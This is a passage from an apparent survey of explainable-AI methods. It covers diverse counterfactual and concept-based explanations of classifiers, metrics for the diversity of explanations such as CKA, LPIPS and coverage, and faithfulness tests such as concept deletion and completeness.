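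$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell\bigl(f(c_i), y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't lead to the desired answer $y$. It drops to zero once a counterfactual is far enough past the decision boundary, so proposing an enormous income doesn't reduce it any further. The second term is the counterfactuals' average distance $d$ from the original input. The third term uses a determinant to reward variety among the counterfactuals.

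For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical. Suppose a bank has rejected a loan application. "Earn $10,000 more" and "earn $10,500 more" might be 0.1 apart, which gives a determinant of $1 - 1/1.1^2 = 0.17$. "Earn $10,000 more" and "pay off a credit card" might be 1 apart, which gives $1 - 1/2^2 = 0.75$. In a larger set, a single duplicated pair makes the determinant 0 however far away the others are, whereas the average distance could still be large.

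The reward levels off as the distance grows. Moving the second counterfactual 2 units further from both the first one and the applicant would raise the determinant from 0.75 to 0.94. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the search would reject this move because the second term would add a penalty of 0.5, which is more than the gain of 0.19. Users can also forbid changes to a feature such as age. In one version of DiCE, a final step undoes small numerical changes that aren't necessary for the new prediction.

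The researchers tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, using 500 people from each and requesting up to ten counterfactuals per person. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and different from one another. Restarting the ordinary search from random points produced more duplicates as the number requested grew, and on the bail data none of the comparison methods found more than six counterfactuals for anyone. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input, because increasing variety reduces closeness.

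Some of the counterfactuals were useless as advice. For example, one defendant would have been granted bail if charged with a lesser offence, or if white. The defendant cannot act on the second counterfactual, but an auditor can learn from it that the model may be racially biased. Which counterfactuals are worth showing therefore depends on whether the user wants to change the outcome or check the model.

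### DiVE and trivial counterfactuals

In photographs, tiny changes to many pixels can change a classifier's prediction without visibly changing the picture, so most image methods search only among pictures that a generative model can produce. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiVE, which uses an autoencoder to compress a face into a short list of numbers, $z$, and to generate a face from any such list. Ideally, each number controls one property, such as hair colour.

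DiVE searches for several changes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ such that the face generated from each $z + \epsilon_i$ changes the classifier's prediction. It penalises large changes to the picture, changes to many entries of $z$ at once, and similarity between the $\epsilon_i$. It measures similarity by the squared cosine, as Ross and colleagues did for the gradients of different networks.

Even so, the search may only find ways to add a smile. Rodríguez and colleagues call such a counterfactual trivial, because everyone expects a smile to affect a smile classifier. To get past it, they measure how strongly each number $z_j$ influences the prediction, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

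$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid z)}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right].$$

The numbers with the highest values probably control the smile. The best version of DiVE uses the full matrix to group numbers that affect the prediction together, and allows each counterfactual to change only one group. If one group contains the numbers that control the smile, the counterfactuals that change other groups have to flip the prediction without changing the smile.

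On CelebA, with a classifier for "young", 51% of this version's counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 44% without the groups and 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier method that gives one counterfactual per image. A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if a second network, trained on other photographs, disagreed with the classifier about it. The percentage therefore also depends on the classifier, since one with few flaws would have few such counterfactuals to find. DiVE's average counterfactual altered 4.6 of CelebA's attributes, compared with 3.7 for Progressive Exaggeration, so a user still has to work out which of them mattered.

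### DISSECT and its controls

DiVE runs a new search for every image, whereas *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains one generator for each classifier, with a fixed number of controls that work on any image. Adjusting a control produces a concept traversal, a series of images in which one property gradually strengthens and the classifier's score rises with it.

The generator receives an image, a number that selects one of several controls, and a target score. Training rewards it for producing realistic images that reach the target score and preserve the rest of the original. All the controls could still make the same change, so the researchers add another network, the disentangler. It compares the images before and after a change and predicts which control produced it. Training penalizes the generator when this prediction is wrong, which pushes the controls to make different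 changes without any concept labels.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on classifiers whose reasons they knew. One classifier accepted an image of a coloured shape if the shape was red or the floor was cyan, and each of DISSECT's two controls found a different reason. When the researchers gave Progressive Exaggeration two controls, both found the same reason. On artificial pictures of skin lesions, DISSECT found jagged borders, asymmetry and uneven colour, which are real signs of melanoma. It also found surgical markings, which were more common in the melanoma pictures but are not a symptom.

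The third test resembled the example at the start of this section. The researchers trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs in which everyone who smiled had blond hair or bangs and nobody else had either. One of DISSECT's controls made the hair blond and the other added bangs. A separate classifier told the two controls apart 95% of the time, compared with 19% for the extended Progressive Exaggeration. But the researchers had planted two biases and asked for two controls. A user with an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know how many to ask for. Someone also has to look at each traversal and name it.

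### Newer methods

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step, have since made the images more realistic, but few diffusion-based methods look for several counterfactuals. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that leading methods could vary their counterfactuals only by rerunning with another random seed. Their method, SCE, blocks changes it has already used. If the first counterfactual removes a bow tie, the next must keep the bow tie and might remove a hat. SCE usually finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image. For a "blond" classifier, one changed the hair colour and another made the face look more male or female, which showed that the classifier also relied on gender.

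*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) puts a concept bottleneck inside the diffusion model. In this method, called C-VCE, the user sets a concept such as "smile" from 0 to 1. The program adds noise to the photograph and removes it again while the bottleneck holds the new concept values. At each step, a classifier's gradient marks the regions that may change, and the program pulls everything else back towards the original.

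On CelebA, C-VCE flipped the prediction in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, an existing diffusion method, but it changed the pixels 31% less. C-VCE produces one picture for each set of concept values. A user can get alternatives by trying several sets, but the program doesn't search for concepts that flip the prediction. The main test, which added a smile to get the prediction "smiling", is trivial in DiVE's sense.

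*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents DeX, a method that gives several alternative explanations in words instead of pictures. DeX explains why a classifier labels a photograph as too private to share, a judgement on which people may differ. The classifier works on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the photograph in a space shared with text.

1. One model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "woman" and "license".
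2. DeX lists every combination of up to three tags. Eight tags give 92 combinations.
3. For each combination, it subtracts the corresponding text direction from the photograph's embedding and checks whether the answer changes to "public".
4. From the combinations that work, it keeps those with the best trade-offs between a confident new answer and a small change, and then picks the three that differ most in meaning.

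For a picture of a driver's license, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency" and another was "driver, photo, issuing agency". DeX found at least one explanation for 99% of the private photographs in one dataset and 92% in another. An older method, CounTEX, reached 100% on both, but often changed more than 50 concepts at once and gave only one explanation per image. DeX can miss a concept if the language model leaves out its tag, as it did with "people" in a photograph of six people around a table.

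Since DeX tries dozens of edits, some might flip the prediction by chance. Baia and Cavallaro tested this by adding random noise to each embedding 200 times. Noise produced a "public" answer with at least 0.7 confidence for only 3% of the private photographs in the first dataset, but for 26% in the second. A confident flip on the second dataset is therefore weaker evidence that the removed concepts mattered.

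The newest method, DiDAE, introduced in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), makes counterfactuals using the concept directions that post-hoc methods find. It takes a dictionary of these directions, for example from a sparse autoencoder, and moves an image's activations along one direction at a time, as far as the highest or lowest value seen in real images. A diffusion model then turns the changed activations into an image. Each direction can give a different counterfactual, so one image can have many. Because no step requires a search, DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

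### Does the picture explain the classifier or the generator?

A counterfactual made with a generative model depends on that model as well as on the classifier being explained. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) gives an example in which the goal is to change a handwritten 9 so that a classifier reads it as a 7. A search that only kept the change small returned an image almost identical to the original. A search through a generative model returned a much more convincing 7, but that image also depended on the generative model. Both images changed the classifier's prediction, so the changed prediction can't show which image is more faithful to the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern about methods that use an encoder unrelated to the classifier.

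The generator can mislead viewers by adding details that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a classifier relies only on the shape of the mouth, but most smiling women in the generator's training photographs wear lipstick. The generator may then add lipstick along with the smile, and a viewer may think the classifier relies on both. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) warn about such unnecessary details in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. They use a heatmap to choose which region may change and keep the rest of the picture intact. This wouldn't prevent the added lipstick, which occupies the same pixels as the smile.

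A generator can also omit some counterfactuals. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, L-DVCE changed the classifier's prediction in 75% of cases and C-VCE in 1%. C-VCE mostly suppressed the change because CelebA contains hardly any bearded women. This is a weakness in an explanation, since it doesn't show users how the classifier treats bearded women. The researchers consider it a strength because the images stay plausible.

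The most informative test keeps the generator fixed and changes the classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which only men smiled and another on photographs without this bias. They counted how often a counterfactual changed the person's apparent gender. The table also includes xGEM+, an older method that they rebuilt with DiVE's type of autoencoder. The last row gives their estimate of each classifier's actual bias.

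| | To "smiling", biased classifier | To "smiling", unbiased classifier | To "not smiling", biased classifier | To "not smiling", unbiased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 12% | 7% | 35% | 8% |
| xGEM+ | 29% | 13% | 33% | 15% |
| DiVE | 22% | 10% | 36% | 7% |
| Actual bias | 75% | 4% | 67% | 0% |

DiVE changed the gender much more often for the biased classifier than for the unbiased one. Its autoencoder had not learned from the biased photographs, so the difference must come from the classifier. But DiVE still changed the gender in 7 to 10% of cases for the unbiased classifier, which suggests that some of the changes come from the generator. DiVE also greatly understated the biased classifier's bias. A user who saw only that classifier's counterfactuals could tell that gender mattered, but not how much.

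Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the generator must be trained on the classifier's data. They trained the autoencoder on some letters of the alphabet, then used it to explain a classifier that was trained on other letters and had learned to rely on the font. DiVE still found non-trivial counterfactuals, though black-and-white letters are far simpler than faces.

A counterfactual can also be faulty because it exploits a quirk of one network's weights. To check for this, the SCE study trains a copy of the classifier from different starting weights and tests whether the counterfactual flips the copy's prediction too. For the "blond" classifier, 98% of SCE's counterfactuals flipped both, compared with 52 to 80% for three other methods. A counterfactual that adds unnecessary lipstick to a smile would still pass this test, because the smile would flip both networks' predictions.

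DiDAE counts a flip as verified only if the real classifier changes its answer for the finished picture and the picture's new activations have moved in the intended direction. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, 40 flips along a direction related to railway tracks, a previously unreported shortcut, passed this check. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those counterfactuals with their original labels. Its accuracy, averaged over both kinds of car with and without tracks, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This small improvement suggests that the classifier had relied on the tracks. The check doesn't require the other concepts to stay the same, so a verified flip may still depend partly on something the generator changed along with the tracks.

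## How is the diversity of explanations measured?

Researchers who generate alternative explanations usually report a score for how much the alternatives differ. These scores are hard to compare because some measure differences in the models' answers, while others measure differences in the concepts, the weight of each concept, or the pictures a user sees. Two explanations can differ greatly by one of these measures and be identical by another. *Many Ways to be Right* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the Rashomon CBM paper, reports four scores for the same networks, so its results show where the scores disagree.

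### Different answers

The simplest score is the Hamming distance, the share of $N$ test inputs on which two models $a$ and $b$ predict different labels:

$$d_H(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_a^{(n)} \neq \hat y_b^{(n)}\bigr].$$

The bracket counts 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. For a group of $M$ models, Feng and colleagues average each of their pairwise scores $S$ over all pairs:

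$$\bar S = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{a<b} S(a,b).$$

Accurate models can't disagree often, so a high Hamming distance may just mean that the models make more mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, a model that uses only stripes and one that uses only the jungle disagree on five, a distance of 0.05. Two copies of the stripes model that each get a random 5% of the photographs wrong disagree on average on $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$, nearly twice as many, although both rely on stripes alone. Dropout had this effect on CIFAR-10, where it produced the highest Hamming distance of the five methods (0.0265) and the lowest accuracy, while its networks' concept values and concept reliance were almost identical.

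Averaging over pairs can also hide duplicates. If a set contains five copies of one network and five of another, and the two networks have a similarity of 0, the average similarity is 0.44. Ten different networks could have the same average but would give a user ten explanations to choose from instead of two. DiCE's determinant would show that there are duplicates, but not how many.

### Different concept values

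Models with the same answers may have reached them through different concepts, so Brown and colleagues compare the concept values themselves. Let $c^{(n)}$ and $\tilde c^{(n)}$ be the values that two proposals give to input $n$. The four formulas are

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{Euclidean}} &= \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n \lVert c^{(n)} - \tilde c^{(n)} \rVert^2}, &
D_{\text{absolute}} &= \textstyle\sum_n \lVert c^{(n)} - \tilde c^{(n)} \rVert_1, \\
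D_{\text{percent}} &= \textstyle\sum_n \bigl\lVert \lfloor c^{(n)} \rceil - \lfloor \tilde c^{(n)} \rceil \bigr\rVert_1, &
\cos(c, \tilde c) &= \frac{c \cdot \tilde c}{\lVert c \rVert\, \lVert \tilde c \rVert}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences and $\lfloor\cdot\rceil$ rounds to 0 or 1. Despite its name, "percent disagreement" is an unnormalized count, so it grows with the size of the dataset.

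If every value is 0 or 1, the absolute difference equals the number of disagreements and the Euclidean distance is its square root, so all three measures rank pairs in the same order. The rankings can differ when some values are fractions. After rounding, 0.49 and 0.51 count as a full disagreement, while 0.51 and 1 count as agreement. The Euclidean distance gives more weight to large differences. A single difference of 1 gives a distance of 1, but ten differences of 0.1 give 0.32.

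Unlike a distance, cosine similarity is largest for identical proposals, where it equals 1. Greedy selection picks the proposal with the largest $D$, so using the cosine unchanged would select copies of earlier choices. Reversing it first, for example by using $1 - \cos$, avoids this. Brown and colleagues define the cosine as a similarity but later call it a distance, without giving a formula for reversing it. Greedy selection with cosine found only one of the seven valid sets in the hexagon, which an unreversed formula could explain. But it found as many single concepts as the other greedy rules did, which would be surprising if it had been selecting copies, so the researchers probably did reverse the formula.

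### The same information in a different order

All four formulas compare the first concept with the first, the second with the second, and so on. When a model learns its own concepts, this order is arbitrary. Take four photographs: a tiger in the jungle, a tiger in a zoo, an empty jungle, and a cow on a farm. Three models describe them with two concepts each:

- Model A has "stripes", with the values (1, 1, 0, 0), and "jungle", with (1, 0, 1, 0).
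- Model B has "jungle", with (1, 0, 1, 0), and "no stripes", with (0, 0, 1, 1).
- Model C has "stripes", with (1, 1, 0, 0), and "water", with (1, 0, 0, 1).

B has the same concepts as A in a different order, with one negated. Any label predictor that uses A's concepts therefore has an equivalent that uses B's. C has a new concept.

| Measure | A and B (same information) | A and C (one new concept) |
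|---|---|---|
| Percent disagreement | 4 of 8 values | 2 of 8 values |
| Absolute difference | 4 | 2 |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Linear CKA (a similarity) | 1 | 0.5 |

By the first four measures, A is further from B than from C, so a selection rule based on any of them would wrongly pick B as the alternative to A. Negation causes the largest error. "Stripes" and "no stripes" differ on every photograph, so the greedy rule would treat "no stripes" as the best possible addition to "stripes". One remedy is to try every way of pairing the concepts, allow each one to be negated, and keep the smallest number of disagreements. That number is 0 for A and B and 2 for A and C.

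Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposes for comparing networks, avoids pairing the concepts. It works out how similar every two inputs are according to one model, does the same for the other model, and compares the results. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives a convenient formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' tables of concept values, with a row for each input and a column for each concept, after subtracting each column's average. Then

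$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\; \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}.$$

For A and B, every column has an average of 0.5. Subtracting it turns A's columns into (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). B's columns are the second of these and the negative of the first, so

$$X^{\top} X = Y^{\top} Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^{\top} Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

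The squared entries of $X^{\top}Y$ add up to 2, and each norm in the denominator is $\sqrt 2$. CKA is therefore $2/2 = 1$, the highest possible value.

CKA stays the same under any orthogonal transformation, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes. These transformations include reordering, changes of sign, and rotations that mix concepts. If a model replaced "stripes" and "jungle" with their sum and difference, suitably scaled, CKA would still be 1, even though few people could interpret "stripes minus jungle". CKA also ignores the order of concepts, which is wrong when they have fixed names. For example, a concept bottleneck model that had swapped "stripes" and "jungle" would still have a CKA of 1 with a correct model.

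The opposite error is also possible, because CKA depends on how widely each concept's values are spread. Suppose two models give the same yes-or-no answers about stripes and jungle for every photograph, but the values for "stripes" are spread four times as widely as those for "jungle" in one model, and the reverse is true in the other. If the two concepts are uncorrelated, CKA is $32/257$, or about 0.12. Rashomon CBMs had an average CKA of 0.34 on AwA2, and this effect may account for part of that low score, since much of their variety lies in the size of the concept values. Rounding the values to yes or no before computing CKA would show how much of the low score is due to this effect.

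### Different reliance on the concepts

An expert who objects to "jungle" wants a model that doesn't rely on it, whether or not the model detects it. To compare concept reliance, Feng and colleagues collect each network's Shapley values in a list $\varphi$ and calculate

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\varphi_a \cdot \varphi_b}{\lVert \varphi_a \rVert\, \lVert \varphi_b \rVert}.$$

If one network gives stripes 0.8 and jungle 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8, the similarity is 0.25. Networks can rely on different concepts while their concept values stay fairly similar. When Feng and colleagues built Rashomon CBMs on a different backbone, ResNet-18, the average CKA on AwA2 was 0.67, but the average similarity of the Shapley values was 0.11.

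This score is closer to what an expert needs, but it treats all concept names as unrelated. If one network relies entirely on "stripes" and another entirely on "striped coat", their similarity is 0. Researchers must also use the same reference value for every network they compare.

The other reliance score is the count of distinct concepts from the earlier comparison of Rashomon CBMs with other methods. If $T_m$ is network $m$'s top ten, the count is the size of the union,

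$$U = \lvert T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_M \rvert.$$

The number of distinct concepts across the networks' top-ten lists is easy to understand, but it gives the tenth concept the same weight as the first. On AwA2, ten networks trained from separate seeds had an average Shapley similarity of 0.93, yet their lists contained 43 distinct concepts. The dropout networks had a similarity of 0.999, and their lists still contained 19 distinct concepts, whereas ten identical lists would contain 10. This is probably because only a few concepts have large Shapley values, so tiny differences decide which of the others make the top ten. A large number of distinct concepts is therefore weak evidence of different reasoning unless the Shapley similarity is also low.

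### Attributions that vary between inputs

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, use the word "diversity" for something else. Their explainer is a separate model that imitates a classifier and connects the concepts to its prediction through a causal graph. For input $i$, it estimates how much the predicted probability would change if concept $k$ were absent ($a = 0$) or present ($a = 1$). Writing $t_k^{(i)}(a)$ for this change and $\bar t_k(a)$ for its average over the $N$ inputs, their diversity score for $K$ concepts is

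$$\mathfrak{D}(a) = \frac{1}{KN} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(t_k^{(i)}(a) - \bar t_k(a)\bigr)^2.$$

Diversity is measured as the variance of each concept's attribution, averaged over the concepts. If "suspicious device" raises the predicted probability of fraud by 0.3 for every transaction, its variance is 0. If it adds 0.6 for half the transactions and nothing for the rest, its average attribution is still 0.3, but its variance is 0.09.

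Two of the researchers' better explainers for the same fraud classifier scored 0.04 and 0.23 when they set concepts to absent. The one that scored 0.04 gave each concept nearly the same attribution in every transaction, so its explanations of single transactions were close to one general explanation of the classifier. The measure helps detect this, but it doesn't compare alternatives, so two explainers with the same score could agree on every transaction or disagree on all of them.

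### Different counterfactuals

Researchers who generate counterfactuals also disagree about what should differ. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) sorts 33 methods by whether their counterfactuals differ in the criteria they satisfy, in their feature values, or in the actions they suggest. Two counterfactuals satisfy different criteria if, for example, one stays as close as possible to the original while the other changes as few features as possible.

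The largest group, 24 of the 33 methods, is designed to produce counterfactuals with different feature values, a goal Laugel and colleagues consider the hardest to justify. "Earn $10,000 more" and "earn $30,000 more" are far apart in value but ask a loan applicant to do the same thing. Some methods instead count the features on which two counterfactuals differ. The count is 1 for these two, and 2 for "earn $10,000 more" and "pay off a credit card". Laugel and colleagues also argue that users can't choose between counterfactuals unless they can see the difference. They make an exception for developers debugging a model, because widely spread values can show where its answer changes.

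A picture has no columns to count, so researchers often use LPIPS, a score based on the activations that a trained image network produces for two pictures. It is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they look less alike. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiME and generated counterfactuals $x_1, \dots, x_5$ for each photograph in five separate runs. Their diversity score is the average over the ten possible pairs:

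$$\sigma_L = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i<j} \text{LPIPS}(x_i, x_j).$$

A year later, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), by the same researchers, presented Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE) and used the same test. This method is unrelated to the ACE that clusters image segments.

| Method | Average LPIPS | Source of the variety |
|---|---|---|
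| DiVE | 0.044 | A loss term that rewards different changes |
| DiVE, changing one group of properties at a time | 0.086 | The same, plus the groups |
| Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations | 0.110 | Random noise |
| The same, with varied denoising settings | 0.144 | Random noise and the settings |
| DiME | 0.213 | Random noise |

By this score, DiME's random noise produced more diversity than DiVE's deliberate search. But LPIPS measures how different the pictures look, whatever the cause. Five portraits with the same added smile could score high because their backgrounds differ, though they give only one reason. The score might also be low for a pair of portraits that gives two reasons, such as a smile and bangs, because each change affects only a small part of the picture. In the later paper, Jeanneret and colleagues say that DiME's diversity comes partly from regions that should not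 change, such as the background.

The comparison probably even overstates the diversity of the researchers' newer method, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations. DiME has no step that keeps irrelevant regions fixed, so they switched off that step in the newer method for this test. With the step on, the pictures would show more clearly what mattered to the classifier, but the diversity score would probably be lower. The DiME study also included pictures that failed to change the classifier's answer. DiME succeeded about 98% of the time in the main experiments, so this may have made little difference to its own score, but it could raise the score of a less reliable method.

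Ghandeharioun and colleagues score what they call distinctness. After training the generator, they train a new classifier on the same task as the disentangler, predicting which control changed an image. Random background changes can't easily raise the score because they don't help the classifier identify the control, although a background change that always accompanied one control would help.

A method can score well on distinctness even if its changes don't affect the classifier being explained. On pictures of coloured shapes, a comparison method called β-TCVAE-mod scored 100%, the same as DISSECT, but none of its pictures changed the classifier's answer to "yes". Accuracy can also be high when the new classifier never identifies the right control. On the artificial skin lesions, another method, CSVAE, had a distinctness accuracy of 85.1% but a recall of 0. The accuracy probably treats each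 control as a separate yes-or-no question, to which "no" is usually correct. DISSECT also has an advantage in this test because its generator was already trained against the disentangler.

### Finding explanations that are known to exist

A set of explanations can be diverse by any of these scores and still lack the one an expert would have chosen. Coverage measures this, provided that someone knows all the valid explanations in advance. If $E^*$ is the set of valid explanations and $P$ the set of proposals,

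$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\bigl\lvert \{ e \in E^* : \text{some } p \in P \text{ matches } e \} \bigr\rvert}{\lvert E^* \rvert}.$$

Duplicate proposals don't raise coverage, and meaningless ones rarely do, because they are unlikely to match a valid concept. A method can raise its coverage by returning more proposals, so a fair comparison gives every method the same number, as Brown and colleagues did.

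The result also depends on what counts as a match. Brown and colleagues set the threshold at an F1 score of 0.9. If the proposed concept and the true one are both present in $TP$ inputs, only the proposed one in $FP$, and only the true one in $FN$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A concept may match any true concept or its negation, so models A and B count as the same explanation. But the threshold would be too low for the 100 photographs. If stripes and jungle appear together in 47 photographs, stripes alone in three and jungle alone in two, F1 is $94/99$, or 0.95, and "jungle" would count as a match for "stripes". The threshold is just high enough to separate different concepts in the hexagon. Of the two most similar concepts, one contains five of the six clusters and the other contains four of those five, so their F1 is $8/9$, or 0.89.

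Measuring coverage requires constructed data, because real outcomes don't come with a list of valid explanations. If the list were incomplete, a method would get no credit for a good explanation that the researchers hadn't thought of. Even in the hexagon, the list depends on how combinations are counted. Brown and colleagues count seven in their experiment but write "more than 7" in their introduction, perhaps because a valid set of three concepts still works when an unnecessary fourth is added. Constructed data are also usually simple, so a method that covers every explanation of six clusters of points may do much worse on photographs.

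Researchers can also build the classifier's rule into the data, so that they know which properties the explanations should find. DISSECT found all the planted properties for both the coloured shapes and the biased smile classifier. But the smile classifier learned from real photographs, so it may have relied on properties other than the two planted ones, and nobody knows how many of those DISSECT missed.

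## How is the accuracy of a concept explanation measured?

Diverse explanations are useful only if they are also accurate, and researchers measure at least four kinds of accuracy:

- *Label accuracy* is the share of inputs for which a model predicts the right label.
- *Concept accuracy* is how well the detected concept values match the truth.
- *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network computes, including the network's mistakes.
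- *Completeness* is how much of the network's output someone could recover from the concept values by any means.

A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) tested CBMs on PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with labelled parts. The models that passed only yes-or-no values to the label predictor got 98% of the concepts right but only 9 to 10% of the labels. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a label predictor given the true concept values reached only about 12% label accuracy. A standard CBM, which passes on fractional scores, reached 71%. That is far more than the 40 concepts allow, so most of its accuracy must come from leakage. If the models were compared only by label and concept accuracy, the standard CBM would look better despite this leakage.

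The table adds three more mismatches. Its last two rows use an error measure explained below, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Case | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| CBMs with yes-or-no concepts on PartImageNet | Concept accuracy: 98% | Label accuracy: 9–10% |
| CBM trained only on whether two digits have an odd sum | Label accuracy: F1 of 0.90 | Concept accuracy: F1 of 0.09 |
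| ICE's explanations of an object classifier | Same top class as the network: 98.9% | Faithfulness: error of 0.628 |
| A network's own concept directions with random weights | Completeness: nothing lost | Faithfulness: error of 0.862 |

### Deleting concepts

A common test of faithfulness deletes concepts and tracks the predictions. If an explanation rightly gives "stripes" the largest weight, deleting stripes should do more damage than deleting anything else. *FACE* (2025) deletes concepts from the activations in order of importance. If $A_j$ is the accuracy that remains after the first $j$ of $m$ deletions, the score is the area above the accuracy curve, or roughly

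$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (1 - A_j).$$

If deleting three concepts one by one lowers accuracy to 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.1, the score is 0.73. If deleting them in the opposite order lowers it to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.1, the score is 0.40, so the first ranking is better. An insertion test starts from a blank set of activations and measures how quickly accuracy recovers as the important concepts are added back.

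A steep fall in accuracy after deleting concepts doesn't always mean the explanation has found what distinguishes a class. In *FaCT* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply after only a few deletions, but the concepts responsible were a small set that contributed to every decision.

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use, partly because nobody has settled how to delete a concept. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and CRAFT sets the concept's value to zero. The choice of replacement value alone can reverse a ranking. For example, a network might compute its tiger score by adding its values for "stripes" and "jungle", which are 0.9 and 0.6 in one photograph. Setting each in turn to zero lowers the score by 0.9 for stripes and 0.6 for jungle, so stripes rank as more important. But if their averages in the training data are 0.8 and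 0.1, setting each to its average lowers the score by 0.1 for stripes and 0.5 for jungle, so jungle ranks as more important.

Their other objection is that deletion can produce inputs unlike any the network has received, and the network may behave erratically on them. For example, *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tests deletion on a classifier that receives proportions that add up to 1. It tries three replacements: zeros, equal proportions and the training average. The classifier would never receive the zeros in normal use, because they don't add up to 1. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack that exploits this weakness by changing how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, to hide the model's dependence on an undesirable feature.

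*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts to fix this problem. A method called ROAR retrains the network after each deletion so that the altered inputs become familiar. Later work on a method called ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. ROAD fills in the gaps instead of retraining the network. Another drawback of retraining is that it tests a different network. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, a network that had relied on stripes could learn to rely on the jungle instead and still reach 95%, so stripes would look unimportant.

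*Why Fake?* (2026) transplants concepts between inputs, so it doesn't have to choose a replacement value. It combines the concept values of one input with the remaining activations of another. The resulting prediction of a deepfake detector followed the concepts in 87.34% of cases. The concept values and the activations are each realistic, but they may not belong together.

### Completeness and reconstruction

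A different approach leaves the input alone and tests how well the concepts can stand in for the activations. ConceptSHAP's completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, compares the accuracy achievable from the concept values with that of the original network:

$$\eta = \frac{\max_D \text{acc}\bigl(g \circ D \circ E \circ h\bigr) - a_r}{\text{acc}(f) - a_r}.$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder from the earlier section, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is 90% accurate, guessing gives 10%, and the best decoder reaches 70%, completeness is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. In practice the decoder is a small trained neural network, so a low score may also mean that training went badly.

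The completeness score measures accuracy against the true labels, not the network's own predictions. If the network and the model that uses only the concepts are each 90% accurate but err on different photographs, they can agree on as few as 80% of the photographs, yet completeness would be 1. Concepts with a high score may also make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues point out that the network may then be relying on something that is hard to explain.

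ICE's test compares the network $f$ directly with $f_A$, the version that uses rebuilt activations. Zhang and colleagues calculate two numbers over $n$ images:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\#\{x : f_A \text{ and } f \text{ predict the same class}\}}{n}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{\sum_x |f_t(x) - f_{A,t}(x)|}{\sum_x |f_t(x)|},$$

where $f_t$ is the score of the true class. They considered only the top five classes as candidates, which makes agreement easier to reach. They also suggest a way to avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations, which is to discard the original final layers and use $f_A$ for the predictions as well. With at least 30 concepts per class, this reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%.

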